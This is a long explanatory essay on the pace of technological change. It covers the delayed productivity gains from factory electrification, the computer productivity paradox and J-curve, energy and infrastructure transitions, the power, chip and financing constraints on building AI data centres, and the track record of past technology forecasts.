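| Period | Electric motors' share of power for driving machinery | Change in output per hour of work | Change in output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 to 1909 | from under 5% to 25% | +14% | −15% |
| 1909 to 1919 | from 25% to 53% | +12% | −18% |
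| 1919 to 1929 | from 53% to 78% | +72% | +52% |

Motors spread about as much in the 1910s as in the 1920s, but output per hour rose six times as much in the later decade. If each motor had brought its full benefit as soon as it was installed, productivity should have grown strongly in the 1910s too. The year 1919 came just after a war, which could distort the comparison, but David and Wright found a similar jump when they fitted trends to the data. Output per hour grew by 1.5% a year from 1899 to 1914 and by 5.1% a year from 1919 to 1929. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

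This timing supports David's argument that how factories used motors mattered more than how many they had. It doesn't show that electricity caused the whole surge, an explanation David and Wright reject as too narrow. War and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively, and workers changed jobs less often. Companies were also investing heavily in new plants, which they could design for unit drive. Because these changes happened together, the 72% rise is a poor measure of what electricity contributed.

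### Why factory owners waited

One possible reason for the delay is that managers needed decades to learn what electricity was good for. Another is that they understood it well enough, but switching wasn't yet profitable.

The supply of electricity was one obstacle. In 1909 factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity on site. According to David and Wright, electrification gained real momentum after 1914 to 1917, when utilities' rates fell substantially in real terms. By 1919 utilities supplied 57% of motor capacity, and small firms that could not afford a generator could buy electricity.

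Existing factories were the other obstacle. David blamed much of the delay on "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". An old mill that is already paid for only has to cover its running costs, while a new one also has to earn back the price of the building. Devine found that utilities had less success selling power to companies that already generated their own than to those building new factories, since few manufacturers would write off working equipment early.

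Two recent studies suggest that factories benefited soon after they electrified. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) compared industries across American counties and found "rapid and long-lasting" gains in labour productivity, contrary to the established account. Cheap hydroelectric power explained part of the gain, but the study concluded that firms had also changed their production methods fairly quickly. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) used records of individual manufacturers in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926 and found that those that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that didn't.

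These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that every factory spent decades learning, but they can be consistent with the national figures. The two studies measure how electrified places or firms did relative to others, and the firms that electrified early may have been those with the most to gain. An industry's average in a county also includes new factories. According to David and Wright, owners before the 1920s often just added motors to their existing equipment. So it is quite possible that factories that reorganised around electricity gained quickly, while much of the early growth in motor capacity took place in factories that had not reorganised.

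On this evidence, old buildings and the supply of power explain more of the delay than slow learning inside each factory does. Learning still mattered, particularly for the engineers and toolmakers everyone else depended on. The cause of a delay matters for forecasts because power can become cheaper within a few years, while usable buildings take decades to wear out.

### The computer paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked in a book review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American businesses had been buying computers since the 1950s, yet productivity had grown more slowly since the early 1970s than before. David wrote his 1990 article in response to this problem, which became known as the productivity paradox. An economist in 1900 could have made Solow's remark about electricity. David pointed out that 1900 was about as far from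 Edison's first lamps and power stations as 1990 was from the first memory chips and microprocessors. Only 3% of American homes had electric light in 1900.

Productivity data soon began to support David's argument. Output per hour in American business grew by about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to 1995, and by about 2.8% a year over the next nine years. Part of the improvement came from the chip and computer industries, whose products were getting better and cheaper very quickly, and part came from firms in other industries that used those products.

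The boom was short, however. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) reports that total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) grew by 1.63% a year from 1995 to 2004 but by only 0.40% a year from 2005 to 2017. By contrast, David and Wright see the 1920s as the start of a period of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. Electricity was therefore a good guide to when the benefits of computers would appear but a poor one to how long they would last.

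### The productivity J-curve

Complementary investment can also distort productivity statistics. Statisticians record a company's purchase of a computer as an investment, but when its staff spend six months learning to use the computer and rewriting procedures around it, the statistics mostly show six months of wages and little output. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are building up this hidden capital and too high once they are benefiting from it. They call this pattern the productivity J-curve, after a line that dips and then climbs above its starting point.

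Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each make goods worth $100,000 a year. For three years, it moves some of them from production to setting up online ordering. They design the process, train their colleagues and teach customers to use it. Every $1 million of staff time spent on this work yields an extra $200,000 of goods in each later year.

| Year | Employees setting up the system | Goods produced | Goods plus the value of new work on the system | Measured output per employee |
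|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $10.0m | $10.0m | $100,000 |
| 1 | 10 | $9.0m | $10.0m | $90,000 |
| 2 | 10 | $9.2m | $10.2m | $92,000 |
| 3 | 5 | $9.9m | $10.4m | $99,000 |
| 4 | 0 | $10.5m | $10.5m | $105,000 |
| 5 | 0 | $10.5m | $10.5m | $105,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the first year, although everyone is working as well as before, because a tenth of the staff are making something that nobody counts. By year 4 measured productivity is 5% above its starting level, which is also misleading. The firm is now using an asset that cost $2.5 million of staff time, but the statistics leave that asset out of the firm's inputs, so the extra goods look like the result of greater efficiency.

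For the growth rate of the whole economy's productivity, Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive the size of the error from a standard model of investment. For one type of capital, such as computers, it is:

true growth − measured growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I − g_K)

The symbols have these meanings:

- z is the market price of a unit of the new capital, and λ is what the unit is worth to the firm once it is installed and working. So λ/z − 1 is the hidden investment that goes with each dollar of recorded investment.
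- I is the quantity of new capital that firms buy in a year, and Y is measured output, so zI/Y is recorded investment as a share of output.
- g_I is the growth rate of investment, and g_K is the growth rate of the stock of capital already in place.

Suppose firms spend 2% of output on computers and make $9 of hidden investment for every recorded dollar. Early on, investment grows by 15% a year and the stock by 10%. The error is 9 × 0.02 × (0.15 − 0.10) = 0.009, so official figures understate annual productivity growth by 0.9 percentage points. Later, investment growth slows to 4% a year while the stock still grows by 8%, and official figures overstate productivity growth by about 0.7 points. Once the two grow at the same rate, the error disappears, however large the hidden investment is.

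This is why the researchers found almost no distortion from research and development, which firms have funded at a steady rate for decades, but a large distortion from software, where investment kept accelerating. In a revised version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that total factor productivity was 11.3% higher than the official measure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017.

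Those figures depend on an indirect estimate of hidden capital, which the researchers infer from share prices. If investors value a company at much more than its recorded assets, the researchers attribute the difference to intangible assets and the cost of installing new capital. They lacked the company-level data to do this for software and hardware, so the 2018 version relied on an older estimate that a dollar of computer capital went with roughly $12 of market value, with a standard error of about $4. Share prices can also be high because a company has little competition or because investors are too optimistic, as many were in 1999.

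The J-curve also does not explain why growth slowed after 2004. In the 2018 version, correcting for hidden investment made the slowdown larger, because the official figures had understated growth by more before 2004 than after.

The J-curve is easy to misuse in forecasting. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Census Bureau data in which most early adopters of industrial AI went through a disruption and then improved, as the J-curve predicts. But a dip alone is weak evidence that a rise will follow. If the firm in the example had spent three years on a system that never worked, its measured productivity would also have fallen at first. An optimist can explain any disappointing number as the bottom of a J, so a forecast of later gains needs separate evidence that firms are building something useful.

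### Could a later technology skip the delay?

Electrification had to wait for power stations and transmission lines, but computers plugged into the existing grid, and most early home users reached the internet over ordinary telephone lines. Yet about 25 years passed between the first microprocessors and the productivity boom of the late 1990s. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) found that the productivity slowdown was stronger in the computer era than in the electrical one. Existing infrastructure makes a technology easier to adopt, but the computer's record gives little reason to think that it removes the delay between adoption and benefits.

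New firms are a more promising way around the problem, because they have no old plant to protect. The bicycle maker Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut in 1897 with workshops in six wings, a plan that would have been very awkward with shafts and belts running from a central engine. In *Modeling the Transition to a New Economy*, Atkeson and Kehoe (2007) give a theoretical reason why new firms matter. In their model, a factory gets better at its own methods as it ages, so a well-practised old factory can at first outperform a new one with superior technology. Owners therefore keep old plants, and the model reproduces the slow spread of electricity. But it produces a similar delay in other transitions only if firms begin with a large stock of know-how about the old technology. In an earlier version, *The transition to a new economy after the Second Industrial Revolution* (2002),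 they doubted that electrification was a useful parallel for the computer paradox.

If they are right, the delay should be short in work where there is little to unlearn, and other major technologies need not take the decades that electricity did. The evidence from electrification fits this, since new factories could adopt unit drive from the start while old ones held back. But the gain to the whole economy depends on how fast new firms take business from established ones or force them to change. Amazon opened in 1995 with no shops to protect and a business designed around the web, but in 2024 all online sellers, including the old retail chains' own websites, still made about 16% of American retail sales.

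## How do power, factories and other infrastructure limit the pace?

Like electric motors, most major technologies need physical infrastructure before many people can use them. Cars, for example, needed paved roads and filling stations. Such infrastructure changes slowly, however good the new technology is.

Infrastructure limits the pace partly because owners rarely scrap working equipment, as the history of factory electrification shows. If power stations last 40 years and demand isn't growing, only about one in 40 comes up for replacement each year. Even if every new station used a better technology from today, half would still be the old kind in 20 years. *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions* (Grubler, Wilson and Nemet, 2016) gives the example of catalytic converters, which clean car exhaust. After regulators required them, all new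 cars had one in less than a year, but converters took 10 years to reach 80% of all American cars and 20 years to reach 98%.

A railway or power line is worth little until it is complete, so one missing permit can hold up the whole project. Developers proposed SunZia, a 550-mile power line from New Mexico to Arizona, in 2006, but construction began only in 2023, after long disputes over the route.

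Grubler and colleagues compare transport changes in the United States and the Soviet Union by measuring how long each took to go from 10% to 90% of its final level. The time varied greatly with the type of change. Replacing steam locomotives took 12 years in the United States and 13 in the Soviet Union, because the new engines ran on existing track. Upgrading the track took 26 and 27 years. Building the American rail network took 54 years, and the growth of all transport infrastructure took about 80 years in each country. Two countries are a small sample, but the close match between a market economy and a planned one suggests that the physical work set much of the pace.

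### Slow and fast energy transitions

Researchers have studied these delays most closely in energy. The geographer Vaclav Smil is the best-known advocate of the view that energy transitions take generations. *The history and politics of energy transitions* (Sovacool, 2016) gives his figures. Coal first supplied more than 25% of the world's energy in 1871, more than 500 years after the first commercial mines opened in England. Oil passed 25% in 1953, 94 years after Edwin Drake drilled the first commercial well in Pennsylvania. In the United States, natural gas took 70 years to go from 1% to 20%, and nuclear power took 38 years to reach 20% of electricity, in 1995.

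The longest of these figures depend heavily on the starting date. The 500 years for coal include centuries before the steam engine, when coal had far fewer uses. American oil's share rose from 2.4% to 24% between 1900 and 1925, though its growth looks slow when measured from the first wells.

In *Energy Transitions* (2020), Smil calculates that fossil fuels supplied 89.8% of the world's commercial energy in 2000 and 90.5% in 2018, despite the growth of wind and solar power. Another common method of converting electricity to its fuel equivalent puts the 2018 share at 85%. Total demand kept growing, so new sources mostly added to the old ones instead of replacing them. According to New Energy World, the world burned record amounts of both coal and oil in 2023.

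Sovacool also describes ten transitions that happened quickly, including these six.

| Transition | Period | Years from 1% to 25% of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Cars that run on petrol or ethanol, Brazil | 2004–2009 | 1 |
| Bottled-gas stoves, Indonesia | 2007–2010 | 3 |
| Improved cookstoves, China | 1983–1998 | 8 |
| Natural gas, Netherlands | 1959–1971 | 10 |
| Nuclear electricity, France | 1974–1982 | 11 |
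| Air conditioning, United States | 1947–1970 | 16 |

Sovacool concludes that both sides are partly right, because the answer depends on what you count and when you start counting. In a reply, Grubler and colleagues point out that the Brazilian figure counts sales of new cars, and that only 40% of the cars on Brazil's roads could use both fuels in 2010. They also say that Sovacool's 25% threshold makes transitions look twice as fast as the usual 50% threshold does. That correction seems too large. On a logistic curve that levels off at 100%, reaching 25% takes about three quarters as long as reaching 50%, so switching to the 50% threshold should lengthen Sovacool's times by roughly a third.

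Their better objection is that many of the fast cases began after the technology had already been tested and refined, which took 22 years on average across 16 energy technologies. Indonesia skipped that period because gas stoves already existed. Its government gave them away with the first bottle of gas while cutting the subsidy for kerosene. The fast cases are good evidence that a country can replace one part of a working system within a decade, but much weaker evidence that anyone can replace the whole system that quickly.

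### France, wartime aircraft and solar panels

France's nuclear programme is the most impressive case, because reactors are large and complicated. After the oil crisis, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced in 1974 that France would generate all its electricity from nuclear power. The nuclear share rose from 4% in 1970 to 10% in 1978 and almost 40% in 1982. France built 56 reactors between 1974 and 1989, though Messmer had wanted 170 plants by 2000. Sovacool attributes the speed to centralised decisions, stable regulation, standard designs and a powerful state-owned utility, EDF, whose own engineers managed construction. France also already had an atomic energy agency, set up in 1945, and the reactors fed an existing grid, so households didn't have to change anything.

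American aircraft production grew even faster in the Second World War, from about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 to about 96,000 in 1944, doubling every year on average. The government paid for plants, guaranteed sales, and in early 1942 stopped the production of civilian cars, which freed workers and machine tools. Even so, Ford's new bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, took about three years from groundbreaking to reach one aircraft an hour. Grubler and colleagues think that similar wartime conditions, including buyers who cared little about price, shortened the early development of jet aircraft and nuclear power. But a government can give only a few projects this kind of priority, because they take workers and materials from everything else.

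A technology can spread quickly without a central plan, as solar power has. It grew from about 1% of the world's electricity in 2015 to about 7% in 2024, faster than most forecasters expected. Factories, mostly in China, make millions of identical panels, and prices fell by around 90% during the 2010s. A panel also starts to pay for itself as soon as its owner connects it, whereas a nuclear reactor produces no electricity until it is finished. However, this growth came six decades after Bell Labs made its silicon cell, and large solar farms still need a connection to the grid.

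### Data centres and the grid

AI developers have some of the same advantages. They fill their data centres with identical racks of chips, will pay a great deal for speed, and can sell the result over the existing internet. The research group Epoch AI tracks construction through satellite images and permits. Its index of this work, *AI data centers*, reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI counts from when land clearing becomes visible, so the figure excludes the time developers spend finding a site and securing power.

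The largest AI data centers have grown very quickly. Epoch AI measures their computing capacity in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. In September 2024, the largest site was xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, also in Memphis, to reach 1.1 million the following month, and calculated that the capacity of the largest site had been doubling every seven months. The largest site it then listed for January 2028, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, was due to have 3.7 million. That would slow the pace to a doubling about every ten months, although developers could still add to their plans.

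Supplying a site with power takes much longer than putting up the buildings. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* argues that the United States is short of grid connections, not energy. Grid operators have to study how a new plant or data centre will change the flow of power before connecting it, and they have a large backlog of these studies. Quartz (2026) also reports long waits for equipment. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the wait in northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market.

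| What a developer or utility needs | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformer | 128 weeks | Quartz |
| Transformer for a power station's generator | 144 weeks | Quartz |
| Grid connection for a power plant (median) | 55 months, up from under 20 in 2005 | Works in Progress |
| Gas turbine | up to 7 years | Quartz |
| Electricity for a new data centre in northern Virginia | up to 7 years | CSIS |
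| New transmission line | 5 to 10 years | Quartz |

Developers avoid some of these waits by generating their own electricity. In Memphis, xAI rented gas generators, which arrive by road but cost far more to run than a large power station. Other developers have bought refurbished jet engines for the same purpose.

Expensive power can be worth it if it lets a data centre start running sooner. Suppose a 1-gigawatt site, which draws about as much power as 800,000 American homes, costs $40 billion. Servers and networking equipment account for $26 billion of that and last six years, in line with Google figures quoted in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). If the equipment sits idle for a year, the owner loses more than $4 billion of its value. Paying 15 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 5 adds only about $0.9 billion to the yearly electricity bill. This is a good reason to believe Epoch AI's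 argument, listed in its index *AI energy use*, that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. But generating power on site doesn't remove the limit altogether, because turbines also have a waiting list.

The existing grid could also carry more than it does. Utilities build it for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so much of its capacity is idle the rest of the time. Mother Jones (2025) describes a Duke University study that found room for nearly 100 gigawatts of new demand if large users cut their consumption by 0.5% over the year, equivalent to shutting down completely for 44 hours. AI training is better suited to such cuts than a hospital is, because a company can pause a training run for a few hours.

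Requests for grid connections are a poor guide to what companies will build. TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026) puts AI companies' requests at roughly one terawatt, which is more than the United States uses at its peak. Some requests are for what GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) calls "phantom data centers", whose developers ask for power without firm plans to build.

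### Local opposition

Data centres used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency, but they cluster in a few places. The Atlantic Council's *To win the AI race, the US needs an all-of-the-above energy strategy* (2025) reports that they used 26% of Virginia's electricity in 2023. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states including Virginia, pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. The price it pays them rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26, partly because of data centres, and customers pay for this through their bills.

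Residents can delay projects through planning decisions. GlobeSt reports that planners in Wilmington, Ohio, shelved an Amazon proposal because of "unanswered questions". Some places have declared moratoria on new data centres, and a headline in the newsletter Faster, Please! mentions lawsuits challenging these as unconstitutional. A project refused in one town often moves elsewhere, so local opposition slows the national build-out only if it becomes common. Local opposition became an issue in the November 2026 midterm elections, and lenders have started to take it into account.

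### Advanced chips

Chip production has so far supported very rapid growth in the world's AI computing capacity, which has increased about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's research. But the supply depends on a few companies. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced processors, and *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) notes that three companies dominate the supply of memory chips.

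New factories won't quickly relieve a chip shortage. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. A similar factory announced in 2026 would open around 2030 if it took as long. Until then, manufacturers can only add equipment to existing plants or make fewer chips for other products.

China builds power stations much faster than the United States, but American export controls restrict its access to the best chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

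### Can companies keep paying for it?

Four companies do much of the spending. Fitzgerald lists their reported capital spending for the third quarter of 2026 and their forecasts for the year. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives Microsoft's quarterly figure. The totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Full-year forecast in January | Full-year forecast in October |
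|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | $200bn | $220bn |
| Google | $51.4bn | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | over $140bn (estimate) | $170bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |
| Total | $210bn | over $640bn | $720–740bn |

The quarterly total was 84% higher than a year earlier. Whether the build-out is bigger than the railway boom depends on what is included. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) puts it at 3.6% of American GDP, compared with a peak of 2.2% for the railways. Epoch AI counts only investment in data centres, hardware and networking, and gets 1.4% for the first quarter of 2026.

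The companies' spending is growing much faster than their income. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports Epoch AI's estimate that infrastructure spending at the four companies and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year, while cash from operations grew by 23%. Fitzgerald's figures show that, as a result, the four companies' combined free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, and that free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter.

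They therefore depend more on investors, who became nervous in the autumn. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its market value in one day after its October results. Credit had already tightened. Parekh reports that companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June but only $23 billion in September. In October three data-centre and energy companies paused or withdrew plans to list their shares (Mark, 2026, *Data-center listings pulled and bonds dumped as AI stocks sell off*). After technology shares fell in early November, banks toughened their terms even for some projects with guarantees from the largest companies, according to Reuters reporting cited in *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (The Culled Criterion, 2026).

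The pressure is greatest on smaller companies that borrow to build data centres and rent them out. One of these, CoreWeave, had about $50 billion of debt and a bond yielding around 15%, according to *Data Center Stocks Fall as Investors Reassess AI Expansion Timeline* (EconoTimes, 2026). Construction delays, such as those caused by a late transformer, add to the financial strain. *AI's financial Jenga towers start to wobble* (Hoffman, 2026) describes projects that rely on a chain of loans, insurance policies and milestone payments, so that one missed step can cause losses for several backers.

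The largest technology companies have not cut back. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expects a significant increase. Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion, but because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, not because it lacked money. The large companies will get less capacity if the firms they rent from can't borrow. Large data centres take up to two years to build, and many of those due in 2027 were already under construction when credit tightened, so a lasting squeeze would probably affect capacity mostly in 2028 and later.

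### Training AI, running it and giving it machines

Training the most advanced models depends on very large concentrations of chips. Epoch AI projects that if past trends continue, the largest AI supercomputer in 2030 will need 9 gigawatts of power, about the output of nine large nuclear reactors. If no single site can get that much power, a developer can split the training across several. Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

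Better methods also reduce the need for new hardware. S&P Global cites research in which the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in pretraining, the main early stage of training, halved about every eight months. At that rate, a company that added no hardware for two years could by the end train as if it had eight times as much. A power shortage would slow the improvement of models without stopping it, though researchers also need computing power to find better methods.

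Running a finished model for its users requires additional power, and the amount depends on how they use it. Epoch AI says that a chatbot query uses less energy than a microwave uses in 10 seconds. Even if each query used that much, a billion people asking ten questions a day would need only about 1.2 gigawatts on average, compared with the roughly 30 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity worldwide at the end of 2025. A new chatbot also reaches people through phones and internet connections they already have, much as the new locomotives ran on existing track.

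Infrastructure is unlikely to delay an AI model's release to the public, but it could well delay the replacement of office workers on a large scale, even after a model can do their jobs. If each AI agent working all day needed 1 kilowatt of data-centre power, a hundred million of them would need 100 gigawatts, more than three times the worldwide capacity at the end of 2025. If better chips and software cut the requirement to 100 watts each, the total would be a manageable 10 gigawatts.

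Automating physical work also requires machines. Factories installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body. If annual output doubled every year after that, as American aircraft production did in the Second World War, the world would have 100 million robots in 2031, about one for every 35 workers. Converting car factories could speed this up, since the world makes around 90 million vehicles a year. But manufacturers would first need a robot worth building in such numbers, and suppliers for its motors, gears and batteries.

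AI can affect the physical world sooner through existing people and machines. A mechanic can use a model to work out how to repair a pump, and a factory can use one to schedule the machines it already has. Carmakers can send new driving software to cars over the mobile network, but it only helps in cars that already have the right cameras, sensors and computers.

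## How accurate have past forecasts of technological upheaval been?

Forecasters have often expected too much too soon, but they have also missed some of the fastest changes of the past half-century. Researchers who checked several hundred long-range forecasts found that just over a third had come true at about the predicted time. That figure depends a good deal on how they graded vague wording and near misses.

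### Grading old forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurologist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts grade each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking). A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or better.

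*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) gave about 45% of the forecasts a passing rating. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the "pervasive business use of computers". The worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the claims, so 45% was well below what they expected, though it might be a respectable score for forecasts covering 33 years. Muehlhauser considers but rejects a kinder reading, in which they meant only that each innovation had a good chance. Kahn and Wiener also gave a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds that work out at between 17% and 83% each, so they must have thought everything on the main list more than 83% likely. The skill behind the 45% is harder to judge, because nobody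 asked other experts in 1967 what they expected. Some of the forecasts were fairly safe, such as multiple uses for the laser, which was already seven years old.

Accuracy also varied by field. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with no more than half in any other field. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, argues that anyone who projected the pace of change forward from 1966 would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport and medicine, and underestimated it only in electronics.

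Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents, including *The Year 2000*. Mullins counted a forecast as successful if the event happened on the predicted date, give or take 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. A ten-year forecast for 2000 could come true between 1997 and 2003, while a forecast made in 1967 for the same year had from about 1990 to 2010. The wider window for longer forecasts may explain why those of more than 20 years did as well as ten-year ones (36% against 34%).

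| Method | Forecasts checked | Documents they came from | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating numerical trends | 80 | 3 | 48% |
| Judging trends without numbers | 37 | 1 | 41% |
| Computer and mathematical models | 109 | 5 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 133 | 4 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 1 | 16% |

Mullins calculated that random guesses would have succeeded 21% of the time and concluded that every method beat guessing. The figures don't support this conclusion for the experts. The statistical test could only detect a method that was clearly worse than guessing, so passing it isn't evidence of being better. But all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report, so they are a poor basis for judging experts in general. Half of the numerical trend forecasts came from a United Nations study of urban and rural population, which changes slowly, so their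 high score is probably only partly due to the method.

The study also found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. But Mullins could calculate timing errors only for the 236 forecasts whose events had happened. This excludes the clearest cases of forecasts that were too early, such as an innovation predicted for 1990 that still hasn't arrived. Including them would probably show that forecasters tended to expect things too soon.

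### Predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions, going back to 1950, of when AI would match human abilities. The predicted dates often differed by 50 years or more. About a third of the predictions they classed as expert gave a date 16 to 25 years away, which is soon enough to make the predictor's work seem important but too far off for the prediction to be proved wrong during most of a career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it, since only 22% of the predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

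Armstrong and Sotala's most striking claim, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a spreadsheet column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority. Armstrong and Sotala had thought the column recorded whether the predictor was an expert, so they counted the futurist Ray Kurzweil and several others as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016) confirmed the error in a post with the same title, and Armstrong then sorted the predictions again.

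| Who made the prediction | AI within 10 to 25 years | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, though each is small. People who expect general AI soon are presumably more likely to choose it as a career, so the optimism of those who work on it may not come from what they have learned there.

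Armstrong and Sotala also have a reason for distrusting AI dates that doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Experts predict well when they quickly find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do every day, but nobody has had that practice with human-level AI. They also distinguish "grind", which is progress that comes from steady work and money, from insight. A manager can often estimate how long a large software project will take, but Armstrong and Sotala thought nobody could sensibly say when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

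### Extrapolating costs

Falling costs are a good example of grind. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested how well simple formulas predict the costs of 62 technologies, from beer to transistors. They did this by "hindcasting": they fitted each formula only to the data before a certain year, used it to predict the later costs and compared the predictions with what had happened. Two of the best-known formulas were:

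Moore's law: y = B e^(−mt)

Wright's law: y = B x^(−w)

Here y is the cost of one unit after inflation, t is time in years, and x is the total number of units ever made. B, m and w are constants that differ between technologies. In Moore's law cost depends only on time, while in Wright's law it depends on total production. Suppose the cost of a battery falls by 20% each time total production doubles. If total production doubles every two years, the cost falls by 20% every two years, and the two formulas give the same forecast. Nagy and colleagues found that production of almost every technology had grown roughly exponentially, so the formulas did about equally well, with Wright's law slightly ahead over long periods.

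The errors were larger for forecasts made further ahead. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues predicted that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. They noted that large solar systems cost about two thirds as much as home systems, which implies around 4 cents for a solar farm in 2020, with a range of 2 to 8. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, the world average for new solar farms that year was 5.7 cents. The forecast was somewhat optimistic, but the actual cost was within its range.

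Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, found that errors in cost forecasts for 53 technologies followed a common pattern after adjusting for how volatile each technology's costs were. Forecasters can therefore estimate in advance how wrong a cost forecast is likely to be, which Kahn and Wiener could not do. But the method needs past cost data, so it doesn't work for technologies that nobody has built yet, and cost forecasts are of little use in predicting who will buy.

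### How often has technology jumped?

Extrapolation fails when a trend breaks. To find out how often that happens, AI Impacts searched 38 historical trends for the jumps described earlier, in which progress runs at least ten years ahead of the old trend. Twenty of the trends had at least one. Many of these trends were so irregular that a jump didn't mean much, so the group also judged whether each jump was a clear break with the past. Ten jumps were clear breaks and put progress more than a century ahead of the old trend.

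| Year | Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser, Egypt | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern*, a steamship | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
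| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German cannon | Greatest altitude of an object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
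| 1987 | A new ceramic superconductor | Highest temperature for conducting without resistance | 140 |

Several of these jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 was already about as fast as an ocean liner, but its range was far short of the 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic. Aeroplanes kept getting faster as their range grew, so when one could finally make the crossing, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best ship. Anyone who had followed both range and speed could have predicted this. Other jumps, such as nuclear weapons and the superconductor, followed new discoveries in basic physics.

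Jumps were also much more common in single features of a product, such as its size, than in measures of how well it did its job overall. Engineers can usually push one feature a long way if they give up others. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. The Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words and stopped working after about a month.

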